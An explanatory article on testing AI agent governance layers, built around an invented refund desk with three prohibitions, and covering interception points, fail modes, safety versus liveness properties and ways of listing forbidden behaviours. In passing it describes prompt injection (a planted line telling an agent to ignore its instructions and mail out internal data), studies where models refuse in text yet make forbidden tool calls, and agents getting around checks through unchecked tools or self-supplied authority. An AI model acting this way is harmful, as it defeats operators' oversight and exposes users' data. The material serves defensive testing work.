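# Testing what an AI governance layer must never permit

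## What a governance layer is, and why a prohibition is harder to test than a requirement

A governance layer is software outside the model that checks an AI agent's actions before they run, refuses the ones the operator's policy forbids, and records each decision. Operators install one when an agent can do things that are hard to undo, such as paying out money or emailing customers, and they don't want to rely on the model's judgment alone. Much of the policy consists of prohibitions, such as a ban on an agent using a particular tool or on large payments going out without a human's approval. Testing the layer therefore largely means testing that certain things do not happen, which is harder than testing that something does, for both practical and mathematical reasons.

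### From tool call to effect

An AI agent is software that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model pick each step. The model only produces text, so it acts on the world by writing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments, such as an order number and an amount. A tool is any function or service the operator has connected, such as a web search or a payment system. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step.

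An operator has good reason not to trust these calls. Agents read web pages, documents and incoming mail, and anyone who can write to those sources can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize a supplier's document in which someone has hidden a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and mail internal data to an outside address. The paper's enforcement system, FORGE, treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and checks each attempt without trying to predict how the model will react.

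The check begins at an interception point, which is wherever the operator's code catches the call. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, studies a governance layer called Oathpost that has four of them:

- a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own program;
- a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools;
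- a proxy on the agent's network connection;
- a hook that a coding agent runs before every tool call.

The information available to the code depends on where it is placed. The wrapper has every argument but not the network destination, while the proxy has the destination and the request body but not the tool's definition.

Code at the interception point sends a description of the call to the policy decision point, the component that answers allow or deny. In Oathpost, the description covers the caller's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, any destination, and a few counters of recent calls. The decision point applies every rule and returns a verdict on each, so a denial includes all the reasons for it. Some decision points can also answer that a human must approve the call first. The interception code must then forward an allowed call to the tool or stop a denied one, and the call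 has no effect on the outside world before this step.

Oathpost writes its record before it replies. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) lists the steps in order: check the policy version, read the counters, look up the tool, evaluate the rules, check approvals and emergency stop switches, write the record, and build the reply. If the last two steps were reversed, a database crash between them could leave a $450 refund paid with no record of who authorised it.

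Sometimes no decision comes back because the decision point has crashed, the network is down, or the answer takes too long (Oathpost's client library waits two seconds). A fail-closed layer then refuses the call, while a fail-open layer lets it run, usually with an alert. Both choices are reasonable, but a fail-closed agent stops working whenever its decision point does, and a fail-open agent runs ungoverned during that time. Oathpost fails open unless the operator changes the fail mode, even for roles whose policy the operator has set to enforce. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a smaller system that lets the call go ahead when an individual check crashes, so that bugs in the checks do not block legitimate work.

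A tester has to know these settings before reading any result, and also whether Oathpost was running in observe mode. In this mode, which operators use to try out a new policy, Oathpost evaluates the policy and records a denial but lets the action proceed. Someone who looked only at the log would wrongly conclude that the action had been blocked.

### The refund desk

One invented example will serve throughout. A shop runs its refund desk with three agents, called triage, support and payments, and four tools.

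| Agent | lookup_order | read_customer | send_email | issue_refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triage | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| support | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| payments | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

That makes twelve pairs of agent and tool, six of them allowed. The policy has three prohibitions:

- R1: no agent calls a tool outside its list.
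- R2: no refund above $500 without a human approval recorded for that refund.
- R3: after a customer record is read, no email to anyone but that customer.

The rules are worded similarly, but a decision point needs quite different information to apply them. For R1, it needs only the pair triage and issue_refund, which it denies.

R2 depends on the amount, which is an argument in the call, and on whether a human has approved this particular refund, which is not in the call. An approval for another order does not count, so the decision point needs a trustworthy record that ties approvals to refunds. Rules like this are common. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs human approval above 5,000 euros, and rates the rule highly suitable for enforcement at run time because the rule is crisp and the relevant facts are available beforehand.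 The agent is also supposed to rank suppliers in a way that stays fair and contestable. Koch leaves that to design, audits and human review because it cannot be reduced to a yes-or-no check on a single call.

Whether R3 forbids a call depends on what the agent did earlier. The support agent may email a courier about a parcel, but once it has opened a customer's record, R3 forbids the same call with the same arguments. Palumbo and colleagues make this point about email in general. The call alone is often not enough to tell whether sending is harmless, because that depends on what the agent read first. A test of R3 therefore needs a sequence of at least two calls.

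### Prohibitions, obligations and what a run can show

R1 to R3 are all prohibitions. An obligation at the same desk might be that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets a reply. Computer scientists call the first kind of rule a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and the second a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) drew this distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. It is usually summarized as "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens".

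Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A $900 refund without approval violates a safety property at the moment it is issued, and nothing later can undo the violation. The requirement that every customer eventually gets a reply is a liveness property, because a customer who has waited a week may still get one tomorrow.

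Real requirements often combine a prohibition with an obligation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Large refunds wait for approval and then go out" splits into a prohibition (no payment before approval) and an obligation (payment after it).

A governance layer can enforce only the first half of that. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised what a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution, and Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result: only safety properties, though these include access rules that depend on history, such as R3. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds the same boundary for checks placed in front of an agent's tools. Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The check has to decide about the payment before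 anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. If it lets the payment through and no confirmation follows, the money has gone. If it blocks the payment, it has blocked an agent that might have complied. (A deadline changes the classification, since "a reply within 24 hours" fails at a definite moment. But a layer that can only refuse calls still cannot produce the missing email.)

Prohibitions alone are not enough because, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A governance layer that refused every call would comply with R1, R2 and R3, but no refunds could be processed. Tests of its refusals therefore need to be paired with tests of what it must allow.

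*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks obligations and prohibitions separately. The tool runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls (requests to the operating system) and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. Its conformance analyses measure whether the agent meets obligations, such as following the guidance developers supplied for a task. A failure can be established only when the run ends, and the result is a score for a developer to interpret. Its safety analyses check prohibitions, such as never reading a private key. One system call is enough to show a violation, so the result is an alert. Each kind of analysis misses problems that the other detects. Among tasks whose three runs all passed the ordinary tests, the agent had ignored the developers' guidance in 17% of cases, which breaks no prohibition.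 An agent that follows instructions an attacker has tampered with meets its obligation while doing something forbidden.

If a tester sends the refund desk a $900 refund with no approval and the money goes out, that one run proves that the layer broke R2. If the tester sends ten thousand such refunds and the layer stops them all, the tester knows only that it stopped those ten thousand. It might still let through a refund that gives its amount as text instead of a number, or one that cites an approval for another order.

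If a system must be able to refund $40 on a returned order, one run in which the $40 arrives shows that it can. When a test of the prohibition R2 passes, the tester sees only that the forbidden action didn't happen. The layer may have refused the call, but it's also possible that the payment service was down, the order number was wrong, or the agent never tried. A pass for any of the last three reasons is called a vacuous pass.

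A prohibition is harder to test than a requirement that a finite record can settle, but not every requirement is of that kind. Like a prohibition, "Every customer eventually gets a reply" can't be confirmed by any finite run, because it has no deadline and covers customers who have not written in yet.

### Pérez-Acle's theorem

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) shows how far better evidence could help if running tests is not enough. An AI assistant submits a program, and a gatekeeper must decide from its code whether it will ever perform some forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. The gatekeeper may read the code, run it, and take as long as it likes. The only requirement is that every verdict come with finite evidence that a machine can check.

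A class of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the class. The class of unsafe programs is confirmable because we can run a program until it opens the safe and record the step number. Anyone can then check the claim by running the program for that many steps.

The safe programs are not confirmable, and the proof starts from the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Stopping is confirmable, since one can run the program and wait. If never stopping were also confirmable, running the two confirming procedures side by side would settle every case, which contradicts Turing's result.

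1. Take any program *M* and any input *w*.
2. Write a new program that simulates *M* on *w* internally, with no outward effect, and opens the safe if the simulation finishes.
3. The new program is safe exactly when *M* never stops on *w*.
4. Suppose some procedure could confirm every safe program. Applied to the new program, it would confirm that *M* never stops.
5. The construction works for every *M* and *w*, so the procedure would confirm every case of never stopping, which is impossible.

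Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it or found a counterexample. Consider a short program that tries the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program will never open the safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and the safe stayed closed, as one would expect whether the conjecture is true or false.

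The theorem also covers two rules that are even harder to test. If a program must never let its published output depend on a secret, or must eventually answer every request, neither the compliant programs nor the violators can be confirmed. Requirements that a program visibly do a particular thing on a particular input, such as call an audit function, are among the easiest to test. A finite record can confirm that the program did it, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo that.

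This result concerns the worst case, which ordinary programs seldom come near. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest (24 instructions), watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and watching for 16 steps missed 2.9%. Watching for 128 steps missed none, at any program length. For any number of steps, there are programs that first violate the prohibition later than that, but someone more or less has to write them on purpose.

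A time limit also changes the answer, because running a program for *T* steps settles whether it opens the safe within *T* steps. But no shortcut is always right. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. A checker that answers well before the time limit is wrong about that program, so a checker that is never wrong must sometimes take roughly *T* steps, about as long as running the program in a sandbox. A gatekeeper can also be cautious and admit only programs of some simple, recognisable form, but it will then turn away many harmless ones.

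The refund desk's layer escapes the theorem in one important respect, because it doesn't have to predict everything an agent will do. It checks one call at a time and can stop a forbidden call when it arrives. Pérez-Acle lists monitors of this kind among the mechanisms that change the problem. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular finite policy, such as R1, which is a table with twelve entries. It does apply to any claim that a finite number of clean runs proves an agent, or an arbitrary piece of enforcement code, will never do the forbidden thing.

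### The policy, the code and the agent

A tester at the refund desk could be testing any of three things, and mixing them up produces confident nonsense.

The policy can be wrong, as when somebody types $5,000 where R2 should have $500 and the layer enforces the typo. Or the policy can be right and the code that enforces it wrong. Shaw distinguishes errors of translation, where the interception code loses an argument or alters a number on the way to the decision point, from errors of acting, where the answer comes back as a denial and the code forwards the call anyway. A third possibility is a mistake in the decision logic that every check shares, so comparing one check with another won't reveal it. The outcome also depends on whether the agent attempts a forbidden refund.

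Even a formal guarantee covers only part of this. The one that Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended, that the system catches every relevant action before it takes effect, and that accurate facts reach the policy. These assumptions are reasonable for a proof, and a test suite should check them.

Testing the layer requires sending it a forbidden call, and the simplest way is to send the call directly, without the model. The most common mistake is to treat a model's refusal as a sign that the layer works. If the payments agent replies that it cannot issue a $900 refund without approval and makes no call, the decision point receives no request, and the result would be the same if R2 were deleted from the policy.

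A model's refusal in text is also an unreliable guide to what the agent will do. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave harmful requests to six models that were at the frontier early that year, with mock tools from regulated fields such as medicine and finance. All six sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden call, and this happened 219 times even under system prompts that stressed safety. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests, both as plain chat and with tools available. Of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting, depending on the model. The 10% figure is weak evidence of safety because it comes from Command R 7B, which called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

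Newer models may well do better, but the separation between agent and layer would still matter. Cartagena and Teixeira kept the two separate by scoring every forbidden attempt as a failure of the model, even if the enforcement code then blocked it. They found that models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate whether or not enforcement was active. At least in their setting, blocking calls did not discourage the models from trying.

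### Terms used in testing

| Term | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Negative test | A test that attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the layer stops it. | Payments calls issue_refund for $900 with no approval on record. |
| Permitted twin | A test that differs from a negative test only in the fact that makes the action forbidden. The layer must allow it. | The same $900 call, with an approval recorded for that refund. |
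| Vacuous pass | A pass from a test that never exercised the rule it is meant to check. | The $900 refund fails because the order number does not exist. |
| Positive control | A companion test showing that, without the rule, the forbidden action would have happened and the tester would have seen it. | With R2 switched off, the $900 goes out and the test registers it. |
| Oracle | The rule by which a test decides whether the observed result is correct. | The payment service received nothing, and the log holds one denial citing R2. |
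| Property-based testing | Stating a rule that must hold for all inputs and letting a program generate inputs that might break it. | Thousands of generated amounts above $500, none approved, all to be denied. |
| Differential testing | Giving the same input to systems that should behave alike and comparing the results. | One refund call sent through a tool wrapper and through a gateway. |
| Fault injection | Breaking a component on purpose to see how the system, or its tests, respond. | Stopping the decision point while a refund waits for an answer. |
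| Mutant | A copy of the policy or its code with one deliberate small change. A test suite kills the mutant by noticing the change. | R2 with $5,000 in place of $500. |
| Equivalent mutant | A mutant whose change makes no difference to behaviour, so that no test can kill it. | R1 and R2 listed in the opposite order, where the layer always applies both. |

Positive controls are probably the least familiar item here to people who write ordinary software tests. Shaw used one when testing whether Oathpost ever loses a record. The checker found no missing decisions in 70 runs with injected faults, but that could have been because it was unable to detect them. So Shaw also ran it on a version of Oathpost whose database confirmed each write before saving it to disk. That version lost seven decisions over five runs, and the checker reported all seven.

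## Listing the forbidden behaviours

A negative test needs a forbidden action to attempt, so a test suite can't be more complete than the list of prohibitions behind it. The refund desk came with three rules ready-made. A real operator usually starts with a set of tools, a policy document and some worries, and has to turn those into rules as definite as R1, R2 and R3. The work goes roughly in this order:

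1. Write down which agent may use which tool, and forbid every other pair.
2. Take each allowed tool and ask how a call to it could do harm.
3. Ask who might want to abuse the system, and how.
4. Go through the law, the contracts and the company's own policy, sentence by sentence.
5. Add what has already gone wrong, here or elsewhere.
6. Reword every entry so that a test can settle it, and find all the tools that could cause the effect it forbids.

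### The complement of the allowed list

The refund desk allows six of its twelve pairs of agent and tool, so R1 forbids the other six:

- triage may not call read_customer, send_email or issue_refund;
- support may not call issue_refund;
- payments may not call read_customer or send_email.

This is the only source that gives a complete list, because the table is finite and every cell is either allowed or not. The list also stays complete when the desk changes. If the shop connects a fifth tool, the table gains three new pairs, and R1 forbids each one until somebody allows it.

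The weakness is that the complement takes the allowed list as correct. If support never needed read_customer in the first place, nothing in the six forbidden pairs will reveal it. (Tests drawn from policy sentences miss surplus permissions too.)

### Allowlists and blocklists

R1 relies on default denial, meaning the layer refuses any pair nobody has allowed. A blocklist does the opposite and allows every action except those on a list of bad ones. Marcus Ranum, who wrote firewall software in the 1990s, attacked blocklists in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) under the name "enumerating badness".

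Ranum argues that listing the legitimate programs on a computer is less work than listing the viruses. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. The list of legitimate programs also doesn't go out of date whenever somebody writes a new virus. Executives objected that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program they relied on. Ranum replied that chief technology officers should know what their technology is doing.

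An operator whose agents have four tools can say what each agent needs. This is much harder for an agent with a command line and an open-ended job, and operators of such agents tend to fall back on blocklists. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real command blocklists for AI agents don't fully block what they aim to block, because the rules match the form of a command and not its effect.

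So Ranum was right about blocklists, and the executives had a point about the burden of the alternative. A review of benchmarks suggests that this burden is bearable for agents with one narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Only five stated checkable rules for an agent's behaviour across all its tasks, and all five concerned agents of this kind.

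An operator can enforce with an allowlist and still test with a list of prohibitions. If the tester's list omits a forbidden pair, that refusal goes unchecked, but the layer still refuses the call because the allowlist doesn't include it. The same omission from a blocklist used for enforcement would let the action through.

### Forbidden uses of allowed tools

Default denial over tools covers only R1. The payments agent is allowed to call issue_refund, so a layer that checks only which agents may call which tools would not stop a $900 refund made without approval. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. Leveson and Thomas point out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a safety engineering manual, that engineers would never have put a command in the system if it were always unsafe. Likewise, every tool on an allowed list is there because some calls to it are useful, and the dangerous calls differ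 from the useful ones in their arguments, recipients or order.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three permitted tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in the email to colleagues, discloses what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and the agent calls only permitted tools.

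An operator can extend default denial to a call's arguments. Ranum did this for an online banking client, whose load balancer diverted any request that didn't match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. At the refund desk, the equivalent rule would be "payments may call issue_refund for up to $500, or for more if a human has approved that refund". This version is probably safer, because the layer refuses a call that meets neither condition, such as one with an unreadable amount. But whoever writes the policy has to know about the $500 limit, with or without default denial.

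Rules about the order of tool calls are the hardest to see in a table of tools. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built a governance layer for agents that do military staff work. In one scenario, an agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list, and sends the aircraft. Each call is acceptable on its own, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft flying under a medical marking, which the agent's standing orders forbid.

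Kekatos and colleagues also tested a checker that examines each call separately. It missed six of their nine attacks and refused three of nine legitimate runs, because it had no record of whether someone had already given permission. Their full system, which keeps the history, stopped all nine attacks in its stricter setting and refused no legitimate runs. They designed the attacks against their own rules, so the result is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

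How often real rules depend on earlier events varies with the agent. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a system that enforces policies on agents through the operating system, and examines 607 policies alongside the code repositories they apply to. Of these, 28% depend on what happened earlier, and 214 contain an exception introduced by "unless". (R3 depends on earlier events, and R2 could be written with an "unless" exception.) Hong and colleagues, whose policies come from customer service, cars and medical records, found that only 5 of 93 enforceable rules needed more than simple checks.

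### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that safety engineers use in fields such as aviation. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then takes each command that a controller can give and asks how it could produce a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways. Here they are for the payments agent's issue_refund call:

| How a command can be unsafe | At the refund desk | What goes on the list |
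|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it. | A customer returns an order and never gets the money. | An obligation, which the layer can't enforce. |
| The controller gives it. | $900 goes out without approval; $400 goes out on a $40 order; the money goes to somebody else's card. | R2, and two prohibitions that R1 to R3 don't cover. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The agent pays first and a human approves afterwards. | A clarification of R2: the approval must come first. |
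| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | Nothing, because a refund is over at once. | Nothing for this call. |

The two new prohibitions come from the handbook's advice on commands with parameters. The analyst should ask what happens if the value is too small, too large or in the wrong direction. A $400 refund on a $40 order is too large but stays under R2's limit. A real shop would want rules for both cases, but the refund desk has only three rules to keep the example small.

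Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but that completeness covers only the ways a command can go wrong, not the contexts in which it can happen. An analyst who never thinks about stolen cards won't list a refund to a stolen card, however carefully they fill in the table.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to agents by starting with the people an agent affects. The analyst lists what each person values, restates each value as a loss, and looks for behaviour that would cause that loss. The calendar agent's user values privacy, so the agent is prohibited from emailing anyone data that should be kept private from them. The other people at the meeting value being told in time, so the agent is obliged to email every attendee straight after each change. Finally, before writing requirements, the analyst decides which losses matter enough to address.

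That step is necessary if a machine does the analysis. Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA tool with GPT-5 on an assistant for medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They sampled 205, had a model merge those into 77, picked 20 at random, split these into 43 single requirements, and removed duplicates to leave 38. Random sampling is fine for a research study, but an operator would have to rank the candidates by the loss each is meant to prevent.

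The governance layer also issues commands (allow, deny, ask a human), so the same four questions apply to it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this for an AI tool that helps engineers with hazard analysis. The hazards identified in the paper include model calls that never reach the log and governing principles that change between runs. The paper ties each resulting constraint to the specific place in the code that enforces it. At the refund desk, the equivalent of the second hazard would be a policy that changes after a human approves a refund but before it is paid.

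### Misuse cases

Hazard analysis starts from the commands, but requirements engineers also have a method that starts from people with bad intentions. A use case describes something a user wants to do with a system, and a misuse case describes something the system should not allow. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001), recommend writing the ordinary use cases first, because misuse depends on there being something to use. The analyst then adds the likely wrongdoers and what each would attempt, and checks which ordinary functions they would need. They consider this last check important because an attacker can often do most of the damage with a system's normal functions.

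Suppose a dishonest customer wants $900 without human review and asks for two refunds of $450. Both are under the limit, so R2 permits them. Sindre and Opdahl's template has a field for the business rules that each misuse case breaks. Here the field would be empty, so the analyst would know that R2 is too weak. The shop could change R2 to cover the total refunded on an order.

Misuse cases also get people to write down rules that seem too obvious to mention. In a magazine for requirements engineers, van Deursen and Cannegieter list questions such as whether a customer should be able to change their own privileges. Any stakeholder would answer "Of course not!", so nobody asks the question or writes the rule into the specification.

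The method does poorly on harm without a wrongdoer. Nobody would have invented a villain for the calendar agent.

### Law, contracts and company policy

Much of what an agent must not do is already in writing, but it is difficult to turn into checks. A legal or contractual clause often contains several prohibitions at once. Kekatos and colleagues start with a clause that allows casualty records to go only to facilities covered by a sharing arrangement, and only with authority for that casualty. They split it into a check on where the record may go and a check on whether somebody gave authority beforehand. Authority for a different casualty doesn't count, just as an approval for another order doesn't satisfy R2.

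Hong and colleagues measured how much of a written policy a fixed rule can decide. They took two existing policies, one for customer-service agents and one for in-car assistants, and treated each sentence as a candidate. A third policy, for the medical-records assistant, combined 50 rules written by a language model with the 38 from the hazard analysis.

| Policy | Candidates | Requirements on the agent | A fixed rule can decide |
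|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench, generated) | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The first step removed more than half of the customer-service sentences. Some only gave information, such as what a user's profile contains, and others set requirements for the wider system that the agent could not meet through any action. Checking most of the 93 remaining rules only required comparing a call's arguments with the database before the call ran.

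The remaining 33 requirements were of four kinds: rules about tone, bans on making things up, instructions to follow a procedure in a set order, and rules that depend on common sense (what counts as an explicit request, for example). Hong and colleagues classified the requirements by judgment and regard 74% as a lower bound, but benchmark policies are probably tidier than the average company handbook.

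Converting sentences into rules is now cheap. In *ActPlane*, a coding agent running GPT-5.5 turned all 607 policies into rules that compile, at about $0.03 each, compared with roughly $11 for an engineer. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automatically covered more of the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues than the 23 rules they had coded by hand. But a rule that compiles can still be wrong, and a clause can end up with no rule.

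*NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The hand-written reference rules used to measure violations of a retail policy initially lacked two clauses, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for the same item. Adding them raised the measured violation rate with the compiled checks in place from 3.3% to 6.9%. The checks hadn't changed. They had no rule for either clause and had always let those calls through, but the violations weren't counted earlier because the reference rules lacked the same clauses.

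*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) shows how a policy can lose a condition when it is loaded into an enforcement engine. Its pipeline matched the reference answer exactly on about 44% of 714 sentences. The resulting policies were loaded into a standard engine, which gave the expected answer in all 390 checks. But that engine can't evaluate conditions, so a permission that should lapse when registration closes became permanent. The fix was a stricter export that leaves conditional permissions out of the engine and lists them for the application to check. Testing only whether the engine enforced its rules would have produced a perfect score with or without the fix.

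To guard against missing clauses, Palumbo and colleagues' pipeline splits the policy into numbered single requirements and maps these to rules in both directions, which exposes any requirement or rule without a counterpart. To catch distorted rules, a model describes each rule in plain language without seeing the original sentence, then compares its description with the source. The numbering is worth copying even when people write all the rules by hand.

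### Past incidents

Past incidents are stronger evidence than brainstorming that a failure is possible. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them in a public repository. The tester should add that exact sequence as a test and also identify the general rule it broke, which here is that nothing from a private source may go to a public destination. R3 applies this rule to the refund desk.

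Past incidents include only failures that happened and that somebody noticed, so they are a poor basis for a list of forbidden behaviours. They are still a good way to check the list, because if an incident breaks none of the rules, a rule is missing.

### Wording a prohibition

An entry is ready for testing when it specifies an actor, an effect, a condition and the evidence that would show a violation. The first three roughly correspond to the controller, command and context in an STPA entry. The evidence is included so that a tester knows where to look.

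| Rule | Actor | Forbidden effect | Condition | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Any agent | A tool runs for that agent. | The tool is not on the agent's list. | An entry in the tool's own log |
| R2 | Any agent | More than $500 goes out as a refund. | No human approved that refund beforehand. | The payment service's ledger, set against the approval record |
| R3 | Any agent | An email goes to anyone but the customer. | The agent has read that customer's record. | The mail server's log, and the order of the calls |

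R3 might have begun as a line in a staff handbook: "Agents must not share sensitive customer data inappropriately." *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that words like "sensitive" depend on context for their meaning, and formal policy languages can't express that context. The solution is to replace each vague word with a fact the layer can check, even if the fact doesn't match the word exactly.

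Text leaves this desk by email, so the rule replaces "share" with "send email". The layer can't determine which data are sensitive, but it can detect whether the agent has opened a customer's record, and anything the agent writes after that might contain something from it. "Inappropriately" becomes "to anyone but that customer". The rule is then "After an agent reads a customer's record, it sends no email to any address except that customer's."

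The new rule is stricter than the old sentence in that it blocks a harmless note to the courier, but looser in that it lets the agent send the customer internal remarks from the customer's own file. Taken literally, it also stops the support agent from emailing either of two customers once it has read both their records, because reading one customer's record forbids email to the other. The old wording was too vague to reveal this problem. The shop has to decide what should happen in that case, and a fresh session for each customer is probably the simplest answer.

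Hong and colleagues make a similar trade-off with a rule against offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Their checkable version blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A machine can test that without judgment, but the rule also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back". Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong payment costs.

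### The advice to avoid "not"

All of these rules break a well-known guideline. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, tells writers to avoid the word "not" because it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. The list of things a system should not do is also endless. The guide instead recommends saying what the system should do, so that "shall not fail" becomes, for example, a requirement for at least 95% availability.

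A requirement that something must "not ever" happen is hard to test because one violation disproves it, but clean runs are only weak evidence that it holds. The recommended fix, replacing "not ever" with a percentage, doesn't suit prohibitions. A 95% availability target permits failure 5% of the time, which may be fine for a website. A rule that 95% of large refunds must have an approval would change the policy by permitting one in twenty to go out without one.

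A closer positive version of R2 would be "The layer shall deny every issue_refund call above $500 that has no recorded approval." This helps because a tester can verify each individual denial, but "every" covers as many cases as "never" did, so there are still infinitely many to test. The new version is also narrower. If money can leave the shop by some route other than issue_refund, the layer can meet this requirement while the shop loses $900. Sindre and Opdahl would say that the shop not wanting the payment is a requirement, and the way the layer prevents it is design.

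INCOSE allows an exception where a tester can verify the "not" unambiguously. R1 to R3 meet that standard for any single call or sequence of calls. Both sentences are worth keeping, with the prohibition as the rule and the positive version as the expected result in each test. Two of the guide's other rules are useful as written: the responsible party should be the subject of the sentence, and each condition should have its own clause.

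### Effects, not tools

After their main experiments, Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around their own governance layer. They found that an agent could break the rule about where casualty records may go, even though the rule was correct, because some of the tools that could put a record somewhere didn't pass through the check. Proving every clause correct would not have revealed this gap. The team concluded that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools and not on the set of clauses.

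They had found the gaps through three separate accidents and, remarking that "three accidents are not a method", wrote a coverage test. For every tool that can place a record, the test tries to place one in a forbidden location and passes only if the tool refuses. After the repairs, all five such tools pass.

The same test is easy to set up for the refund desk. The tester writes down each forbidden effect and every tool that can cause it, and runs the prohibition against each of them. Today only issue_refund can pay money out, so R2 needs one set of tests. Suppose the shop later adds a tool for issuing store credit. A rule that mentions issue_refund would not apply to a $900 credit. A rule about money or credit leaving the shop would, and the coverage test would fail until the new tool went through the check. (R1 has to name tools, since its whole purpose is to limit which ones an agent can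 reach.)

The hard part is then working out which tools can cause which effects. Tools have side effects that their names don't suggest. For example, if the payment service emails customers a receipt with a free-text note, issue_refund also sends email. Kekatos and colleagues don't claim that their audit was exhaustive. A cautious tester assumes that a new tool can cause every effect on the list until somebody has checked.

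They found a second kind of defect in the evidence behind a rule. The agent could itself supply the authority the rule required. Their layer now records who issued each authority and ignores any that came from the agent. R2 already requires a human approval, but a test of it should include an approval that the payments agent recorded.

### What a list of prohibitions misses

Even a complete list of forbidden behaviours doesn't cover things the agent should do but doesn't. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much this matters. In one of its examples, an agent legitimately uses a secret key for a task, then leaves it where others can read it. Every action the agent took was permitted, and the harm comes from its failure to secure the key afterwards.

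Coding agents using two models ran on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests working code for security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol then attributed each unsafe result to one or both of two causes.

| Model | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 30.00% | 56.92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.52% | 45.60% |

The exact rates won't carry over to a refund desk. They come from programming tasks, cover only runs whose code passed the functional tests, and depend on a model's judgment about what counts as an omission. That judgment can be ambiguous, since "failed to check for expired sessions" and "wrote a login that accepts expired sessions" can describe the same bug. Still, omissions outnumber forbidden actions for both models, so a list made up only of prohibitions would leave out much of what goes wrong.

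Operators also cannot simply delegate the problem to another model. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models records of agent runs and asked which obligations remained open. The best found 48.97% of them, and a model they trained for this task found 57.52%.

Some obligations can be rewritten as prohibitions on the next action. The layer can't make the support agent answer a customer, but it can block the agent from opening another customer's record until a reply to the first has gone out. This rule has an actor, an effect, a condition and evidence, so a tester can treat it like R3. It doesn't ensure a reply if the agent stops working, so the shop still needs someone to look for customers who never heard back.

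## Building a test that cannot pass for the wrong reason

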